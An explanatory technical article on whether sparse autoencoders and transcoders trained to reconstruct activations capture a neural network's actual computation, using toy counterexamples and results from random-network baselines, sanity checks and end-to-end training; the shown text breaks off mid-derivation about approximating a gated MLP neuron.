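# Why sparse dictionaries trained on reconstruction may miss a network's computation

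## What a sparse dictionary is trained to do

A sparse dictionary is a large set of vectors that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network, so that adding a few of them together approximates the network's internal state on any one input. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Sparse dictionaries are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Researchers hope that each vector will stand for something a person can name. Critics reply that a dictionary can closely match the internal state without showing how the network computes it.

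### Activations, weights and layers

A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector of $d$ numbers and then change these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network produces at one point inside it on one input. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text, while the activations differ from token to token.

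Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream. Write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the residual stream as it leaves layer $\ell-1$. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part moves information between token positions. It compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can draw on, turns the match scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses these as weights to add up the value vectors from those positions. Each attention layer has several heads that do this in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function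 such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the MLP's neurons. Because every layer only adds to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the residual stream as the channel through which the parts of the network exchange information.

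### Superposition

Explaining such a network neuron by neuron mostly fails, because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some directions have to overlap, and each neuron responds partly to several of them.

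Overlap does little harm if most features are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ each equal 1 with probability $p$, independently, and 0 otherwise, and the network stores them in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The estimate of $f_1$ is the positive part of $h$, and the estimate of $f_2$ is the positive part of $-h$. Both estimates are exact unless both features are present, in which case the features cancel and both estimates are 0. That happens with probability $p^2$, so this readout recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 99% for $p = 0.01$. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

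Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and neurons that respond to several features are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they can also arise without it. If two features lie at right angles, each on its own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, a single on-off neuron in a world of four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts its own next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron even without superposition. A dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions is therefore a reasonable guess about how the network stores features, but it could be wrong in places.

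### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE is a small separate network. Researchers collect activations from one place in the model, leave the model's weights alone, and train the SAE to reproduce those activations. Let $h$ be one activation, a vector of $d$ numbers. An encoder turns it into a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

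Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are constant offsets. Training sets all four. We call each of the $n$ units a latent rather than a feature because it may or may not match a feature of the network. Latent $i$ has a value $z_i$ and a direction $v_i$, which is column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The reconstruction is $b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i z_i v_i$, and the vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the dictionary. Usually $n$ is several times $d$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons.

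Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the collected activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |z_i|.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as the $L_1$ penalty, and the researcher chooses the positive constant $\lambda$ to balance the two. The penalty adds up the sizes of the latents as a substitute for counting the nonzero ones, which is the number the researcher wants to keep low. Gradient descent can't minimise that count directly, because small changes to the weights rarely alter it and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

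Training could lower the penalty by making every $z_i$ smaller and every $v_i$ longer without increasing sparsity, so researchers typically fix each $v_i$ at length one. The penalty still pushes the values of active latents below those that would give the best reconstruction. The TopK variant avoids both problems by dropping the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of $W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, sets the others to zero, and minimises the squared error. Barez and colleagues report that values of $k$ from 32 to 150 are common.

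The loss uses only $h$ from the model, not the weights that produced $h$ or what later layers do with it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the loss ignores later layers, and they see an advantage in this, because a latent's effect on the output can then serve as an independent check on what the latent means. They also kept the encoder simple because a more powerful algorithm might extract features from the activations that the model itself can't access. One matrix followed by a ReLU is about as powerful as the model's own MLP layers. This is some reason to think that the network could use the features an SAE finds, but it isn't evidence that the network does use them.

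### Transcoders

A transcoder keeps the encoder and decoder but changes the target. It takes the input $h^{\mathrm{in}}_\ell$ of a part of the network, usually the MLP in layer $\ell$, and predicts that part's output $h^{\mathrm{out}}_\ell$:

$$h^{\mathrm{out}}_\ell \approx W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h^{\mathrm{in}}_\ell + b_{\mathrm{enc}}).$$

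The loss is again squared error plus a sparsity penalty. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) the latents read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $z_\ell$ holds the latents that read at layer $\ell$, the prediction for layer $m$ is

$$h^{\mathrm{out}}_{m} \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} W^{\ell \to m}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z_\ell,$$

where $W^{\ell \to m}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder matrix from layer $\ell$ to layer $m$. A model with $L$ layers needs $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, which researchers train together.

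A transcoder is closer to describing a computation than an SAE is, because it models a step from one network state to another rather than a single state. But its training uses only the MLP's inputs and outputs, and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ do not appear in the loss.

### How researchers score a dictionary

Sparsity has a simple measure, $L_0$: the number of latents that are not zero on a token, averaged over many tokens. For the quality of the reconstruction the common measure is variance explained,

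$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the dictionary does no better than always answering $\bar h$. Both measures trade off against each other, so a variance figure means little without the $L_0$ at which someone measured it.

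Neither measure involves the model's behaviour, so researchers also run the model up to the chosen point, replace $h$ with $\hat h$, and let the remaining layers carry on from there. They then measure the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They often convert this rise into a percentage, "loss recovered", by comparing it with the rise from removing the activation. The percentage depends heavily on how the activation is removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original loss is 3.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 3.2. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 8.0, the dictionary recovers 96% of the loss. If replacing it with its average gives 5.0, the same dictionary recovers 90%. Shi and colleagues point out that some published scores use zero as the reference and others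 use the average, so the two kinds of score cannot be compared directly.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_t P(t) \log\left(P(t)/Q(t)\right)$, is a finer measure. It compares the original model's probabilities $P$ for every possible next token $t$ with the altered model's probabilities $Q$, and is zero only when the two agree. Unlike cross-entropy, it also reflects changes in the probabilities of tokens other than the actual next one.

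### Closing a bracket

Suppose a model has to continue the text `([x]`. The correct closing bracket is `)`, because the square bracket is already closed. To get this right in general, the model has to keep track of which brackets are still open.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines a transformer on this kind of task and identifies a 24-dimensional part of activation space that represents the stack of open brackets. It encodes whether each slot in the stack holds a bracket and, if so, which type. An SAE at a suitable layer might find something similar, such as a latent that is active whenever a round bracket has not yet been closed.

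Removing the stack code from the parts of the network that write it lowered the model's accuracy at choosing the closing bracket from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. So the model uses the code, and general damage is unlikely to explain the drop.

The remaining question is how the weights produce the code and act on it. The same study locates the steps by assigning roles to 26 attention heads and MLPs, from encoding the token through updating the stack to picking the closer. A complete answer would also give the arithmetic inside each step. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reviews an example of such an answer, a bracket-matching algorithm written by hand for a two-layer transformer. A head in the first layer attends equally to all tokens so far, with a positive value for each opening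 bracket and a negative value for each closing one. If these values are plus and minus one, the head's output at position $t$ is the nesting depth divided by $t$. The MLP then maps each depth to its own vector, orthogonal to the others, and a head in the second layer uses these vectors as queries and keys to find the latest opening bracket at the current depth.

Trained networks sometimes do something close to this. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies how a transformer trained to have mostly zero weights decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detections over the context, and stores the nesting depth as the size of a single number in the residual stream. From the averaging, the researchers predicted that an unmatched opening bracket earlier in the text should upset the count. When they put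 some in a code comment, the model closed a flat list with two brackets instead of one. Someone who knew only that the number tracks nesting depth, as it does on ordinary text, would have had no reason to expect this error.

Behaviours with similar descriptions can also be arranged quite differently in the weights. In outline, closing a quotation mark and closing a bracket both involve finding the opener and copying its type to where the model chooses the closing token. Yet *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that a small set of components accounts for one much better than the other, and attributes this to how the model distributes the two behaviours over its parts.

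The dispute over sparse dictionaries is about whether knowing what a layer represents also tells us how the weights compute it. An explanation of how they compute it would describe mechanisms, which are pieces of the network's weights, with their nonlinearities, that each carry out one step of the computation. An explanation has mechanistic faithfulness if it matches both the network's output and how the network produces it. Shi and colleagues place mechanistic faithfulness at the top of a scale of six kinds of claim. They test for it by checking whether the explanation predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to, as the averaging account did with the stray brackets. Finding that the loss barely changes when a reconstruction is put back into the network supports only a claim lower on the scale, because a substitute can preserve the network's behaviour without reproducing its computation.

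Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes "features of the activations", which help explain the statistics of the activations, from "features of the model", which the model's own computations use. On the critics' view, breaking up each activation space in isolation is likely to find features of the activations. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

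Four problems suggest that dictionaries trained on reconstruction may miss some of a network's computation. When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one broad latent often splits into several narrower ones (feature splitting), so the set of latents depends on the dictionary size they chose. Dictionaries also fail to reproduce some of the activation, and this reconstruction error may contain part of the computation. A network can spread one computation over several layers, as the bracket circuit does, while an SAE covers only one place in the network. Finally, what a dictionary finds depends on which layer the researcher trained it on, although the network's weights are the same regardless. These problems are part of the case for parameter decomposition, which splits up the weights instead of the activations and is the approach used in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

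## Why reproducing activations does not fix the mechanism

A more general argument underlies the four problems and would apply even to a dictionary that had none of them. Its premises are that a sparse autoencoder's loss depends on the network only through the activations researchers collect from it, and that different mechanisms can produce the same activations on the same data. If both are true, any given dictionary has the same loss on every network that shares those activations, so training can't favour a dictionary that suits one network's mechanism over one that suits another's.

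The first premise follows from the definition of the loss. The second needs an example, and a very small one will do.

### Two networks with the same dictionary

Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, and the data contain only $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, equally often. Network A computes $h = x_1 - x_2$. Network B computes $h = 2x_1 - 1$. Both pass $h$ to the same later layers.

| Input | In the data? | $h$ in network A | $h$ in network B |
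|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | yes | 1 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | yes | −1 | −1 |
| $(0,0)$ | no | 0 | −1 |
| $(1,1)$ | no | 0 | 1 |

An SAE with two latents, one for positive $h$ and one for negative $h$, can reconstruct these activations with one latent active at a time. Training on A and training on B with the same random seed and data order produce exactly the same dictionary. A researcher would probably label the latents "$x_1$ is on" and "$x_2$ is on", and both labels would fit all the data. But the second label is wrong about B's mechanism, because B gives $x_2$ a weight of zero. The error shows up on the input $(0,0)$, where neither latent fires for A but the "$x_2$ is on" latent fires for B, even though $x_2$ is off.

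A and B belong to an infinite family of networks that agree on the data. Every network of the form $h = x_1 - x_2 + c\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is in this family, because $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ on the data. Setting $c = 0$ gives A and $c = 1$ gives B. More generally, take a linear layer with $d$-dimensional inputs and append a constant 1 to each input vector to represent the offset. If the extended inputs span only $r$ of the $d+1$ dimensions, each number in the layer's output could come from a $(d+1-r)$-dimensional family of weights. In the example, $d$ and $r$ are both 2, which leaves one free number, $c$.

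The SAE's loss is less informative than this because it uses the activations without the inputs that produced them. A network that computes $x_2 - x_1$ gives −1 where A gives 1, and 1 where A gives −1. Both inputs are equally common, so the two networks produce the same collection of activations and the same loss. Researchers would notice the difference later, when they look at which inputs activate each latent. That step can't distinguish A from B, because A and B give the same activation for each input.

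Training on more varied data rules out some of the networks that would otherwise produce the same activations, but it does not narrow them to one. Adding $(0,0)$ to the two data points would make the activations of A and B differ, and real dictionaries are trained on far more varied text. But a network could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which uses two neurons and equals $x_1 - x_2$ for every input, so no data could distinguish it from A. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point by distinguishing faithfulness to a network's behaviour from faithfulness to its parameters. The paper's own method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), splits up the weights but can have the same problem. It trains a few parts of the weights to reproduce the network's output on each input, and in some experiments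 the researchers also trained them to match hidden activations, because they might otherwise reach the same outputs by a different computation.

This argument does not show that the dictionary is wrong for network A. Real networks are trained by gradient descent, which favours some solutions over others, and the features that describe activations most compactly may often be the ones the network uses. But a low loss isn't evidence that they are, and only experiments can show how often the two sets of features differ.

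### Structure that the network does not use

Apollo Research's post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) describes several ways in which the structure of a network's activations could differ from the structure of its computation. In one, a network takes two numbers $x$ and $y$ and treats them as unrelated, but every data point lies on a complicated curve. The activations then lie on a curve too, and a researcher who decomposed them might mistake that curve for something the network uses in its computation. Text contains far more regularities than a finite model can exploit, and the activations carry traces of many of them. Fully understanding the activations could therefore be harder than understanding the model.

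An SAE trained on $h$ can also miss what the network computes from $h$. Suppose ten neurons in an MLP together approximate $x^2$. The output weights read a single direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations, but the activations alone don't identify that direction. If we changed only the output weights so that the network approximated $x^3$ instead, an SAE trained on the neurons would be exactly the same. A commenter on Apollo Research's post correctly observed that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is a multiple of the output weights, and so gives the direction immediately. But the gradient depends on the later weights, which the SAE's loss leaves out. The direction would also be much harder to find in a realistic layer. The post imagines one with 40,000 neurons computing 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons that it shares with other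 functions.

The sparsity penalty also affects which latents the SAE learns. Imagine a layer that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers that read colour and shape separately. Four latents could stand for the two colours and the two shapes, with two active at a time, or for the four combinations, with one active at a time. The SAE will learn the combinations because they are sparser. When more features are active, the penalty can favour single features instead. If each of two groups has $k$ active features, latents for pairs need $k^2$ active units and latents for single features need $2k$, so with three active features in each group, the penalty favours single features, which need six active units rather than nine. In both cases the penalty favours the description with fewer active units, but the network may be using the other one.

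One commenter thought this harmless, because anyone who wants the effect of redness can add up the effects of the "red square" and "red circle" latents, and because knowing which concepts a model represents would already be a great success. Apollo Research replied that the same defence works for the raw neurons, which describe the activation with no error. One could also work out the model's features from the neurons by studying the later layers, and if a researcher has to do that anyway, the SAE hasn't found those features. This is a good answer to anyone who treats latents as the steps of the computation, but it has less force against someone who only wants a readable list of the concepts present, because raw neurons rarely provide one. Apollo Research also agreed that the post contains no conclusive argument, and said this was why its title includes the word "may".

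The usual plan for finding the steps of a network's computation is to find latents in each layer and then work out how the weights connect them. But Braun and colleagues point out in the APD paper that training latents to activate sparsely gives no reason to expect few connections between them. Even a simple layer might need a very long description.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

If good reconstruction and readable latents can come from the structure of the data, they should also appear in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained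 weights, and in another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. They also used Pythia as it was before any training. As a control, they fed the trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each version, using 100 million tokens of text. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, based on the texts that activated that latent most. It used the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the latent. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a true example above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped across layers, while the control's scores stayed near chance.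 The trained and randomised networks were also much closer to each other in variance explained than either was to the control.

The scores do separate trained from random networks in some cases. The 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low when randomised, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues found that the gap was narrower in larger models.

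A likely reason is that text is sparse before any network processes it, since most words are absent from most sentences. Suppose a token's vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long, mostly zero list and $D$ holds the directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, which keeps the same sparse list but changes the directions, and an SAE can find the new directions as easily as the old ones. One latent in layer 20 of a fully randomised network was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in Tony Stark and in the name of a lighting firm. The language model described it as nouns for people or bodies with authority over something.

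Latents like this one respond to a single token. In the later layers of the trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens, and some were still easy to explain. The randomised networks almost never had latents like that. So SAEs do pick up something a network learns in training, but the average score doesn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has recovered learned computation. A random network also computes something, even if it only passes on the sparse structure of its input, and its SAE may describe that computation accurately.

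In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the dictionary and left the network unchanged. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In a third, the encoder directions stayed random, which largely fixed which inputs activated each latent. They trained the rest of each SAE as usual.

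Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent sorts texts by properties such as topic, language or sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tests whether replacing some latent values can change one fact while preserving others. For example, some latent values for "Paris" are replaced with those from "Tokyo". A perfect edit changes the country the model outputs for Paris from France to Japan but leaves the language as French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and preserving the others. These results are for the BatchTopK variant with about 160 active latents. BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens instead of on each token.

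| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random fixed decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on readability, and the one with the decoder kept near random scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but they use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. Across three random seeds and several layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

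"Near random" also allows more learning than the term implies. A direction of length one with cosine 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can have the form $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $u$ is any direction of length one at right angles to $r$. Training can thus give it a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Raising the minimum cosine from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.728 to 0.712 and then 0.681, and with fixed directions the score was about 0.56. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, with full marks for preserving facts and none for changing them. At layer 19, every dictionary, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the editing score there is no evidence for any of them.

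The same study also tested SAEs on synthetic 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known random directions, with about 20 active at a time. The researchers gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), while ordinary TopK recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real activations, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others between 7% and 9%.

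This is strong evidence that variance explained is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has found the right directions, but weaker evidence for the argument about mechanisms. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the activations in the simpler setting contained enough information to recover the directions, so the other SAEs failed there for reasons to do with training. Even a dictionary with all 3,200 directions would not show how a network computed them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

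### What interventions add

Defenders of SAEs can reply that researchers don't have to rely on these scores, because they can change a latent and see what the model does. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reviews some of this evidence. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues found that changing activations along SAE directions moved the model's output probabilities more than changing them along other directions, such as principal components. In 2024 Marks and colleagues used similar measurements to assemble latents into circuits. A commenter on Apollo Research's post mentioned Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had turned up a latent for it.

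These results are evidence against the idea that latents are only patterns in the data. In the squaring example, an intervention would expose a latent that lies entirely in directions the output weights ignore, because changing it would not affect the output. But showing that a latent affects the output falls far short of explaining the mechanism. Networks A and B have the same layers after $h$, so every intervention on $h$ has the same result in both. To tell A from B, the researcher has to change something earlier. Replacing the input $(0,1)$ with $(0,0)$ changes $h$ from −1 to 0 in A but leaves it at −1 in B. The stray brackets in the bracket-counting transformer's input were a test of this kind, because the proposed averaging step implies what effect they should have.

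Interventions also leave some doubt about whether a latent has the right direction. Suppose a later layer reads $h$ through $u \cdot h$, and a latent has direction $v$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes the reading by $\alpha\,(u \cdot v)$. If the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is only 0.5, the latent has half the effect that the true direction would have, and the researcher can make up the difference by doubling $\alpha$. The behaviour would then change as predicted, even though the latent is 60 degrees off. Changes along $v$ would also disturb whatever else the network reads from $h$, but a researcher would have to know what to look for to notice. Apollo Research made a similar point in reply to commenters. It conceded that steering gives some sign of whether a feature is causal, but called this "not ambitious enough".

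Even a perfectly predicted effect can come about in a way that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this for activation patching, in which researchers replace part of an activation with the corresponding part from another input. A network with three hidden numbers is enough to see how. Let an input $x$ produce $h = (x, 0, x)$, and let the output be $y = 2h_2 + h_3$. Normally $h_2$ is zero, the output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $y = x$ comes entirely from $h_3$. Now patch along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, using the activation from another input $x'$. The patched activation is

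$$h + \frac{x' - x}{\sqrt 2}\,v = \left(x + \frac{x'-x}{2},\; \frac{x'-x}{2},\; x\right),$$

and the output is $(x' - x) + x = x'$, which is exactly what a researcher would expect if $v$ carried the value of $x$ to the output. Yet the patch didn't touch $h_3$. It took a difference in $h_1$, which nothing reads, and used it to switch on $h_2$, which is otherwise silent.

### Training on the model's output

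If the trouble is that the loss ignores what later layers do with $h$, one remedy is to put them into the loss. End-to-end SAEs, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, have the same encoder and decoder as ordinary ones. Training runs the frozen model with $\hat h$ in place of $h$, as researchers do when they score a dictionary, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |z_i|,$$

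where $y$ is the original model's probabilities for the next token, $\hat y$ is the probabilities with the reconstruction in place, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between them. The reconstruction error has gone from the loss altogether.

The researchers compared both kinds of SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, with dictionaries of 46,080 latents. They picked two that raised the model's cross-entropy loss by nearly the same amount when inserted, 0.145 and 0.144. The ordinary SAE used an average of 69.4 latents per token, and the end-to-end SAE used 27.5. Larger dictionaries or more training data didn't noticeably close the gap. So the critics seem to be right that ordinary SAEs use much of their capacity on structure that matters little to the model's output.

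But the end-to-end SAE had a version of the same fault. Its activations were much further from the original model's at every later layer than the ordinary SAE's were, although the final probabilities were about as good. The frozen layers apparently computed those probabilities from the reconstruction in a different way. Different random seeds also gave quite different latents, which suggests that there are many such ways. The researchers had foreseen this and tried a third loss, which adds the squared error between the original and altered activations at all later layers. The SAE trained with this loss used an average of 36.8 latents per token and raised the cross-entropy by 0.125, and its later activations were about as close to the original as the ordinary SAE's. Training either kind of end-to-end SAE took between 2 and 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary one.

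Methods of this kind help distinguish networks that differ after $h$, but not networks that differ only before it. A network that approximates $x^2$ and one that approximates $x^3$ from the same ten neurons give the same ordinary SAE, but their end-to-end losses differ because those losses depend on the output weights. One commenter thought that such methods largely solve the problem of structure in the data that the network ignores. However, networks A and B produce the same $h$ on the data and pass it to the same later layers, so every dictionary has the same end-to-end loss in both, with or without the extra term. Telling A from B requires information about how the network computes $h$ from its input, and transcoders are the obvious attempt to supply it.

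## Why imitating a layer's input and output is still not its mechanism

Unlike an SAE, a transcoder can distinguish network A from a network that computes $x_2 - x_1$. Its training data pair each input with its output, and the input $(1,0)$ gives 1 in A and −1 in the other network. So part of the argument against SAEs doesn't apply to transcoders. But transcoders still can't distinguish A from B, because those networks agree on both inputs in the data.

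### Linking latents through the weights

Researchers took up transcoders mainly because they make circuits easier to trace. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe why this is difficult with SAEs. Suppose an SAE latent for Polish surnames before an MLP helps activate a latent after it. The path between them runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the gradient of the later latent with respect to the earlier one changes from text to text. A researcher who measures it on one sentence can't tell whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish surname latent sometimes has no effect.

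Now replace the MLP in layer $\ell$ with its transcoder. Each active latent $i$ adds its value times its decoder direction, $z_i v_i$, to the residual stream, and this term is still there when a transcoder in a later layer reads the stream. Latent $j$ of that transcoder takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder row $e_j$. Leaving out the rescaling step, latent $i$ therefore contributes

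$$z_i\,(v_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the number that goes into latent $j$'s ReLU. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. If $v_i \cdot e_j = 0.5$, latent $i$ contributes 2 whenever its value is 4, whatever else the text contains. If everything else adds up to −1.5, latent $j$ is active with a value of 0.5.

The same method, applied to the starting vectors of tokens, lists the tokens that directly activate a latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top of the list included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky". Dunefsky and colleagues used such lists to guess what latents in a later layer respond to without reading any of the texts that activate them. They traced one latent back to an opening bracket, a surname, a year and a semicolon, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most confirmed this. Paths through attention heads took more work,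 and the method takes the attention proportions as given.

Transcoders also seemed to match SAEs in quality. Dunefsky and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders raised the model's loss no more than SAEs of the same sparsity did. They found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. But Shi and colleagues report a contrary result published with Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of dictionaries, in which transcoders did strictly worse than SAEs on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Dunefsky and colleagues had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

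The links are calculated exactly, but for the transcoders. As Shi and colleagues point out, the factor $v_i \cdot e_j$ describes the original network only as far as the transcoder's approximation holds, and nobody has worked out how errors in the approximation carry over to the links. For networks A and B, a transcoder latent for positive $h$ could compute either $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ or $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 1)$, which give the same values on the data. If an earlier latent writes to $x_2$, its link to this latent is −1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the data don't determine the link, even though it was supposed to hold for every input.

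### A different kind of layer

Real data are much richer than two points, and one might hope that they force the transcoder to work as the MLP does. One obstacle is that a transcoder isn't the same kind of object as the MLP it replaces. Each MLP in Google's Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, and Gemma Scope's transcoders for it have 262,144 latents, of which 50 or so are active at a time. The nonlinearity differs too. Gemma and most other recent open models use a gated MLP,

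$$W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\mathrm{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\mathrm{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. If a neuron's row of $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ gives $g$ and its row of $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ gives $u$, the neuron's value is $\sigma(g)\,u$, or roughly the product $g\,u$ when $g$ is large. A transcoder latent can't multiply two readings of its input. It is zero below a threshold and a straight line above it.

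To see what this does, suppose $g$ and $u$ both equal some number $t$ between 0 and 1, and treat the neuron's value as exactly $t^2$. Four latents can approximate it:

$$t^2 \approx \tfrac14\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - \tfrac14) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - \tfrac12) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - \tfrac34).$$

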